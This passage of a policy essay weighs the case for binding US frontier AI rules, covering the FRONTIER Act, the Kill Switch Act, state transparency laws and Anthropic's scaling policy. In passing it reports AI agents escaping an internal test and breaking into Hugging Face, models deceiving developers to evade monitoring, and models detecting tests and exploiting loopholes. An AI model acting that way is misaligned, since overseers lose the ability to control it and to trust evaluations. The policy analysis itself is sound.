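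Tokson refers to a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put it at 5%. The two figures cannot describe the same answers, since a median of 5% means that at least half the researchers answered 5% or less. The rule in the invented example is clearly worth having at 10% but only breaks even at 5%. People who argue about AI policy estimate *p* far more often than *r* or *c*, although the result depends just as much on those.

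Tokson prefers maximin, which compares only worst outcomes and needs no probability at all. The same example looks like this:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | −1 | −81 | −81 | 1 |
| Do not adopt it | 0 | −100 | −100 | 19 |

The rule is the better choice under maximin because its worst outcome is −81, compared with −100 without it. With minimax regret, a related method, we compare each option with the best one in the same circumstances and choose the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. A government that adopts the rule needlessly is 1 worse off than it could have been, while one that fails to adopt it and then suffers the catastrophe is 19 worse off. The rule is therefore the better choice under minimax regret too.

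Using either method amounts to assuming a probability of catastrophe. In this example, maximin would accept any rule costing less than 20, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. A government certain of catastrophe would set the same limit. Minimax regret would accept any rule costing less than 10, the same limit as a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%. Someone who finds those probabilities absurd has good reason to reject the methods.

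Maximin has another major problem when applied to AI. The table assumes that the rule makes a catastrophe less severe, but testing models before release would mostly make one less likely. If a catastrophe happened anyway, society would lose the full 100, plus 1 for the rule. Maximin would therefore reject the rule, however many catastrophes it prevented, because its worst outcome would be −101 rather than −100. Tokson's argument is stronger without maximin, because it concerns extinction, which a law can hardly make milder. A rule that prevents a fifth of catastrophes has the same 5% threshold as one that makes each catastrophe a fifth smaller. Minimax regret supports the preventive rule more firmly, because a government without it could turn out to be 99 worse off.

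All of this assumes that the rule helps. If *r* is zero, the rule doesn't change the expected loss from catastrophe, so no probability or value of *L* can justify it. If *r* is negative, higher stakes count against the rule. Suppose a badly written law drives research to less careful developers and so raises the expected loss by a tenth. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, the law does net damage of 1.5 if *L* is 100 and 51 if *L* is 10,000. Advocates therefore need evidence about what a rule would do.

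### Sunstein's objection and the problem of tiny probabilities

The best-known objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle is that regulation creates risks too. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under Barack Obama, made it in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A drug regulator that demands more trials keeps some dangerous medicines off the market, but it also leaves some patients without a medicine that would have saved them. If a government must avoid every step that might cause serious harm, it can neither approve a drug nor delay it. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle guides them only because they notice some of the risks and overlook others.

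Precaution forbids both giving everyone access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview and blocking it entirely. Anthropic credits the model with finding thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Unrestricted access would give attackers a powerful tool, but a total ban would leave flaws unrepaired until somebody else found them.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defended a narrower "catastrophic harm" version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, regulators should give special attention to catastrophic risks even when they cannot assign reliable probabilities, but they must also weigh a precaution's costs and the new risks it creates. It avoids the paralysis of the broader principle because it compares the options. It would support binding AI rules if the catastrophic outcomes come mainly from leaving developers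 unregulated.

Opponents of regulation worry that it would delay AI, so that people would die whom AI-designed medicines could have saved, or a hostile state would take the lead. Bengio replies that curing cancer a little later is better than risking everyone's death. This argument is persuasive if the delay is short and lowers the risk, but much less so if the delay lasts decades. On rivalry with China, he can say only that uncontrolled AI would threaten both countries, which gives them a common interest but does not ensure that they will act on it.

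The threshold formula poses a problem for supporters of regulation because the probability needed to justify a rule shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. For a loss of 100 million in the example's units, a probability of one in 20 million would be enough. A person could then justify almost any restriction by describing a terrible enough catastrophe. Critics compare the case for AI regulation to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite one.

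Bengio replies that a 5% chance is far too large for the comparison with Pascal, and that the losses do not have to be infinite, because AI could do unacceptable damage well short of extinction. This reply works if the 5% figure deserves some trust. Bengio trusts it "to some extent", much as one might trust economists' long-term forecasts, and says it should not drive policy alone. Someone who thinks the researchers are just guessing has no reason to accept 5% over a far smaller figure, so for that person the comparison still holds.

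A supporter can avoid much of this difficulty by arguing from smaller disasters. The main bill in the House of Representatives counts an incident as catastrophic if it does more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose a rule cost $50 million a year and removed a fifth of the expected loss. For a $1 billion incident, the benefits would exceed the cost only if the yearly probability were above 25%, which is a high threshold. For a $100 billion cyberattack, the threshold would be only 0.25%. This argument depends on ordinary estimates of cyber losses, so people can assess it without forming a view on human extinction.

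### Why Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough

Amodei earlier doubted that legislators could aim a safety law well, partly because of his experience at Anthropic. The company's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards each one triggers. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements for future models, those that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A statute is much harder to correct than a company's own policy. He feared that *r* in the formula would be close to zero.

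He backed transparency laws, including one in Illinois in early 2026, partly so that developers' reports could help lawmakers write better-aimed rules later. He thinks it is now time for those rules, and that governments' current steps are at least a year behind the technology. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he expects AI to outperform the best human experts sooner than that. On that timetable, legislators who wait for the next danger to appear before starting work will finish too late.

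Another reason to regulate early is that inspection may get harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told reporters that it is becoming more difficult to understand why models do what they do (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Her institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. If she is right, an agency that begins now can learn to inspect systems that are easier to examine than later ones.

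Amodei's case is strongest for cyberattacks, because models have found real vulnerabilities and testers can check whether a new model finds more. For biological weapons and loss of control, which he presents as future dangers, his old objection is still reasonable, because a law written today could specify the wrong tests. Part of his answer is a law that requires testing but lets specialists choose and change the tests. That makes the law more flexible, but its value then depends on how good the specialists are.

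Aviation is the model for this arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and it can ground a fleet if a fault appears later. Bengio also cites the FAA as an example of a regulator with enough freedom to respond to new risks. This model is hard to copy because aviation regulators test against standards that engineers have refined over decades, and AI evaluators have nothing comparable yet.

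In September, Amodei went further and published an essay urging developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days later, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it could equally be a reason to take the warnings seriously, since executives rarely ask for rules that would ruin them. However, Anthropic can afford to comply with the rules Amodei proposes, so they would not ruin it.

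### What Anthropic's proposal contains

Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, released with Amodei's essay in June. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but the financial tests would exempt universities and most start-ups.

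Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results, certify every year that they had followed their own safety policies, and issue a report on their overall level of risk at least every six months. They would also have 15 days to tell the government about a serious safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

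Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to engage a third-party evaluator. The evaluator would see the full risk report, use the company's most capable models, and publish its view of whether the company had judged the risks correctly. Anthropic admits that there is no mature evaluation industry yet. It also expects companies to shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random when the stakes are high. A shared industry fund could pay evaluators, so that none would rely for income on the company it was examining.

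On the power to block a model, the framework is more cautious than the essay. Amodei writes that the government should block or reverse a release that fails to meet high safety standards. The framework offers legislators a range of options to "block or deter" dangerous models, and says that they could begin with a lighter version. In the main option, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required reports and evaluations.
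- The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The system would be looser than the FAA's because a developer would not need a certificate before every release.

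Anthropic also suggests limits to keep officials from abusing this power. They might have to sue in court instead of issuing orders themselves, with a faster process for emergencies. They would have to treat equally capable models alike, which is meant to stop a government from punishing companies it dislikes. Another limit would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but if a developer and a qualified evaluator both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could not stop it, even if its own scientists disagreed. A legislature that adopted this limit would be trusting the evaluators almost completely, and Anthropic itself says there are not yet enough of them.

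### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains, puts heavier duties on larger companies:

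- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also retain a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

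The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a standard for adequate safeguards that is close to the cost comparison above. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A model with expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Many people would be unhappy with that result, particularly if the benefits went to the developer's customers and the disaster fell on everyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves both this calculation and the decision to release a dangerous model to companies with a strong motive to release it. The licensed verifiers partly address this objection by checking the company's judgement, but they do not approve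 its releases.

A verifier that found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilfully ignoring one would be a crime.

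Emergency powers over internal use matter because a developer may run its most capable systems for months before it sells them. The bill is weaker in its definition of "imminent" as "present or impending", because courts would have to decide whether that covers a grave danger that might be a year away. The compute threshold is also flawed because the under secretary could raise it but not lower it, even though better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. In its framework, Anthropic anticipates the same problem and suggests moving to a test of what models can do.

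### The Senate draft and other bills

In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar tried a different approach. Their draft would have created a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. It would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged the decision in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

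A duty of care avoids the fixed list that worried Amodei, because what counts as reasonable care changes as people learn more. But developers cannot be sure in advance what the law requires, and with few court decisions to guide them, some would take too many precautions and others too few. A duty of care could work better combined with outside testing, since courts could judge a company's conduct against evaluators' reports.

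The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is narrower. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Yet the bill might not have covered that break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, whereas the agent escaped from an internal test and used an unreleased model.

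Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September they announced plans for a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, which they define to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Under that definition, the ban could cover AI that many developers expect to build within a few years.

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

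None of these proposals had become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a House vote in December. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill. On November 19 she published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trahan might go ahead without him.

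*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the Senate talks had stalled and that negotiators might not introduce a bill before the midterm elections. In November, Cruz said he hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Lieu still wanted to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends in early January, when unpassed bills will lapse.

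Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a binding law would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. It would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and in September he signed a largely voluntary safety accord with the heads of the main AI companies.

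## The case for transparency and preparation first

The states have moved faster than Congress. Three of them have enacted transparency laws, which require developers to publish safety policies and report incidents but do not set safety standards. Some people support these laws only because they cannot get stricter ones. Others support them because they think a government that does not yet understand a technology should collect information and hire people who can test it before deciding what to forbid.

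### *Radical Optionality*

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue for putting transparency and preparation first. Their preview of the essay started from five assumptions. They kept four in the version published in April 2026, and dropped the assumption that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh the risks. The argument is stronger without it, since someone who expects AI to do mostly harm also has reason to want a competent regulator.

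While governments hold off on heavy rules, Winter and Bullock want them to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on preparation. They write that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth taking if it had a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history.

Supporters of binding rules use the same kind of reasoning, but it supports preparation more firmly, because a team of government testers is unlikely to make AI more dangerous and a badly designed licensing law might. Winter and Bullock are less convincing when they treat harm to innovation as a separate matter. If the stakes justify wasting billions of dollars of public money, they also justify delaying some products, provided the delay makes people safer. They doubt that it would, because authoritarian states would continue their own research and richer societies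 may be better at averting catastrophes. Their case against early restrictions depends on those two claims, and they offer little evidence for either.

### Why they reject both the market and strict precaution

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for this. They think that overregulation of nuclear power probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing smoke from fossil fuels. But nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. If AI turns out to have military uses of comparable importance, governments will intervene regardless, and an unprepared government is more likely to do it badly. Industry standards would not be enough on their own either, because a group of companies could not force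 a rival to follow them, even if they were better than any agency's.

This is a good reply to people who doubt that AI will become very powerful, but it works less well against libertarians who expect powerful AI and fear what a government would do with it. Winter and Bullock take that fear seriously. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals.

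Winter and Bullock also reject the strict form of the precautionary principle because it would forbid transformative AI for the foreseeable future, since nobody can prove a revolutionary technology harmless beforehand. Under a milder approach, anticipatory governance, regulators try to predict the dangers and write rules in advance. Winter and Bullock answer that governments predict technology badly and that rules are hard to remove. They cite a 1992 law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once, and the US government's hands-off treatment of the early internet, which has worked out better. Two hand-picked cases cannot show how often early rules fail. They also argue that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run, but that record comes from technologies whose accidents people survived.

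Finally, supporters of transparency and preparation argue that a treaty banning frontier AI has no realistic chance of adoption soon, so even people who want one should back these measures in the meantime. Events so far support this, since Illinois passed its law in 2026 and Congress passed nothing. But the argument holds only if passing a weak law does not leave legislators unwilling to pass a strong one.

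### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock would start by requiring AI companies to share information. They distinguish transparency requirements, under which companies publish information, from reporting requirements, under which companies send it confidentially to an agency. Publication lets academics and journalists check a company's claims, but confidential reports can include more detail without exposing trade secrets. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule that, by their estimate, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once reporting works, Winter and Bullock would add audits of whether each company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it.

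Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53 protects only those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risk. Winter and Bullock want a federal law that protects anyone at a frontier developer who reports a serious danger to the right agency, even if the developer has broken no law. They point out that a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview without warning. Senator Chuck Grassley has introduced a bill of this kind, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

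Legal definitions also need to keep up with the technology. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and revise the definition, because amending a statute can take many months or fail. This is less democratic, since voters have less influence over an agency than over a legislature. The Supreme Court has also recently limited how much power Congress can delegate to agencies. Winter and Bullock also favour rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous capability in a test.

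None of this helps if the government has nobody who can interpret the results. The US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish it in law, widen its role and fund it properly. Britain has a much smaller economy, but its counterpart to CAISI receives ten times as much money (Bullock, 2026). The US government also pays far lower salaries than AI companies do. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private experts that officials could call on in an emergency.

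The last major measure is to protect model weights from theft. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability before release can hold the model back until it has safeguards, but this only helps if nobody else has a copy. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of federal grants and contracts.

### The evidence dilemma

Preparation partly answers what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped produce. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench ineffective measures, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

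The dilemma may be getting worse, because models now more often detect tests and exploit loopholes in them. Companies already have to act without clear answers. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend any policy, and people who accept their description of the problem can still disagree about what to do.

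In 2025 that disagreement became a dispute over whether AI policy should wait for evidence or be used to produce it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had set out the second position in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024). The group separates two objections to safety rules. One is that nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so there are no statistics on how likely one is. The group replies that geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt although it had been quiet for over a century. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because geologists could draw on studies of many other eruptions and no AI takeover has happened yet.

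The group has a better reply to the other objection, that nobody knows which safety standards to require. Even if today's safety tests were worthless, that would be an argument only against making developers meet a standard. Regulators could still make them run tests and report the results, and would learn from those results what standard to set. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had similarly argued that the United States was falling behind other countries in how much information it collects from leading AI firms. Casper and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who led separate papers in the 2025 dispute, both helped write the *International AI Safety Report*.

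California's legislators put the argument into practice in *California SB 53* (2025), which the law firm Steptoe describes as reflecting the work of a frontier AI working group appointed by the governor. In the bill's findings, they cite the governor's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* as a sign that advances in AI could pose catastrophic risks. They chose transparency as the remedy, and added that they might need further legislation if smaller developers' models became dangerous.

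A duty to report can produce only the evidence that companies have, which can show how present models behave in tests but not how a much more capable successor will behave. Legislators also need to decide in advance what finding would justify stricter rules, or each report may become a reason to wait for the next one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest concrete triggers for governments to reconsider their plans in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. One is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help, and another is AI that substantially automates over half of AI research. A similar but not identical measure to the second is the share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with only high-level supervision. If that share keeps rising as fast as it did in 2026, the second trigger could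 be met before Congress passes a bill.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, a period that ended in April 2026. Anthropic stressed how fast models were improving, noting that the best score on a set of real programming problems had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. It warned that if governments delayed, they might respond to a scare with hasty laws that slowed progress and still failed to prevent harm.

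It wanted regulation to do three things:

- Make companies publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to verify them.
- Give companies a reason to make those policies effective, since transparency alone would let them "declare very weak safety and security practices".
- Stay simple and narrowly aimed at the risks, so that pointless rules did not discredit the useful ones.

By the end of the period, governments had put some transparency measures in place. California's law had been in force since January, and New York had passed one that would take effect in 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contained similar duties. Congress had enacted nothing comparable, and Winter and Bullock wrote in the period's final month that frontier development in the United States was "almost entirely unregulated". The two state laws did not require independent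 audits and did little to strengthen weak safety policies.

Anthropic's warning about cyberattacks was well timed. In 2023 the company predicted real risks within two to three years, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was finding many serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since asked for binding tests.

### The three state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as versions of one template. They cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and place most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under these laws, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying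 out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

Large developers must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The laws differ more in their deadlines and enforcement:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
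|---|---|---|---|
| Date signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 (amended March 2026) | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
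| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Legislators in California and New York weakened the first two laws before they took effect. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and kept companies' assessments of their internal models confidential. New York had originally set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois, by contrast, then became the first state to require outside safety audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.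 The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The New York and Illinois laws are meant to provide early warning, but they define a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury, so a developer whose frontier model was stolen would have no duty to report the theft as an incident until someone was hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but these definitions exclude most near misses in AI.

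Both states partly make up for this by requiring large developers to send summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers send these to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois developers will send theirs to the state's emergency management agency.

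### Disclosure without the power to stop a release

Critics who want binding rules object that a developer can publish a weak safety policy, follow it exactly and release a dangerous model. None of the three laws would let an official prevent that. A developer can also rewrite a policy it finds inconvenient, and in New York and Illinois it need only publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Illinois auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and its own policy, but does not have to judge whether the policy is good enough. The fines are also small, since a first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

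Supporters can answer that the laws still constrain companies. A developer could previously ignore its own safety policy quietly, but in New York and Illinois it will risk a fine for doing so, or for misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Both laws also leave existing legal remedies in place, so people who sue after an accident could use published assessments to help show that the company knew of the danger. Winter and Bullock think the prospect of such lawsuits is one of the main reasons companies avoid large-scale harm.

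Their more basic reply is that transparency is only a first step, and that stricter rules can follow if the reports reveal an intolerable risk. This is reasonable if the danger develops slowly. If it develops quickly, the government may learn of it but have no legal power to respond, because the authors chose not to ask for wider emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by pairing reports with temporary orders that a court can review.

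### Whether capacity would come in time

Winter and Bullock assume that competent institutions take years to build, which can also weaken their case. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, in which case it may arrive before the preparations are finished. They also think that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. New York's office will publish its first report on incidents, with any proposed changes to the law, in January 2028. The Illinois agency has until January 2029.

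Sarma and colleagues treat short timelines as a reason to prepare faster. Binding rules would require preparation too, because an agency with the power to block a model needs people who can tell whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic's proposal depends on evaluators who mostly do not exist yet. Building this capacity is therefore worthwhile on any timeline, but a short timeline weakens the case for waiting until it exists before passing stricter laws. Legislators could pass those laws while building the capacity.

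### Reporting as a burden

WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that during the debate in Illinois, the technology coalition TechNet objected that mandatory audits would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations". Companies also have more work to do when deadlines differ between states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points to New York's 72-hour limit as another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

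The burden has grown since the Biden administration proposed an occasional email. A large developer in Illinois will have to file an annual disclosure statement, maintain a framework that covers ten topics, send regular risk summaries, pay for a yearly audit and contribute to the state's administrative costs. Yet the leading companies already write most of these documents voluntarily, and small firms fall below the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. The burden seems modest for companies of this size, although it would be harder to defend if nobody used the reports.

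Winter and Bullock think that states generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports securely or make much use of them, and that the federal government should do this work. New York and Illinois are nevertheless collecting such reports. Winter and Bullock would prefer a single federal transparency law to replace the state ones, but they oppose preemption before Congress has agreed on a replacement. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress passes few laws, so if the ban had survived, the country might have gone a decade without even these reports. Illinois allows developers to comply with an equivalent federal law instead of its own, provided that law includes independent audits.

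## The case for voluntary guardrails, and how well they have held

Companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks before California, New York and Illinois required large developers to do so. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, two years before California's governor signed SB 53. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. People who think the stakes are high but prefer company commitments to law can draw most of their reasons from this history.

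Companies can adopt rules before a legislature has drafted a bill, and they can correct bad ones quickly. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. The policy at first required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. Anthropic found that this pushed its teams towards frequent tests instead of good ones, so in October 2024 it changed the interval to six months. If the shorter interval had been in a statute, a legislature would have had to amend it.

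The first company to adopt a safeguard also shows its rivals that the safeguard is practical. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's. Legislators can then copy what has worked, as they did in the three state laws and the European Union's code of practice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies can try different approaches, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow one standard across countries with different legal systems.

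Few supporters want voluntary measures to replace law permanently, and many see them as a stopgap or as the best anyone can get from the present Congress. The main worry is that a company can drop an inconvenient promise as easily as a mistaken one. In the earlier cost comparison, a rule that costs 1 and removes a fifth of a loss of 100 is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. If a company voluntarily adopts and pays for the same safeguard, but then has an even chance of abandoning it under pressure, the safeguard removes only a tenth of the loss on average, and the threshold rises to 10%. The real threshold could be higher still, because a company is most likely to abandon a safeguard when competition is fiercest, which may also be when the danger is greatest.

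### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework is a set of conditional promises about models that the company has not built yet. In its standard form it has five parts:

1. A dangerous capability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.
2. Tests that indicate how close a model comes to having that capability.
3. A threshold, above which the company's ordinary safeguards are no longer enough.
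4. The stronger safeguards that the company must have in place once a model crosses the threshold.
5. A promise to delay training or release if those safeguards are not ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has a threshold of this kind for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The matching safeguards include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic calls this package AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and first activated it in May 2025.

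Testing has turned out to be the hardest part. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. That was a reasonable choice for one company, but Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking rivals and governments to do the same.

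Another threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A developer crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years' progress takes one, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. For example, if computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). The new pace must also be double the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July, and writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

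### What the third version changed

Anthropic has weakened the fifth part of its framework, the promise to hold back. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has no such general commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. The first group includes keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, and the second includes security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing model weights, which Anthropic had previously presented as something it would do alone.

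The company justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore promises to delay its own work only in two situations:

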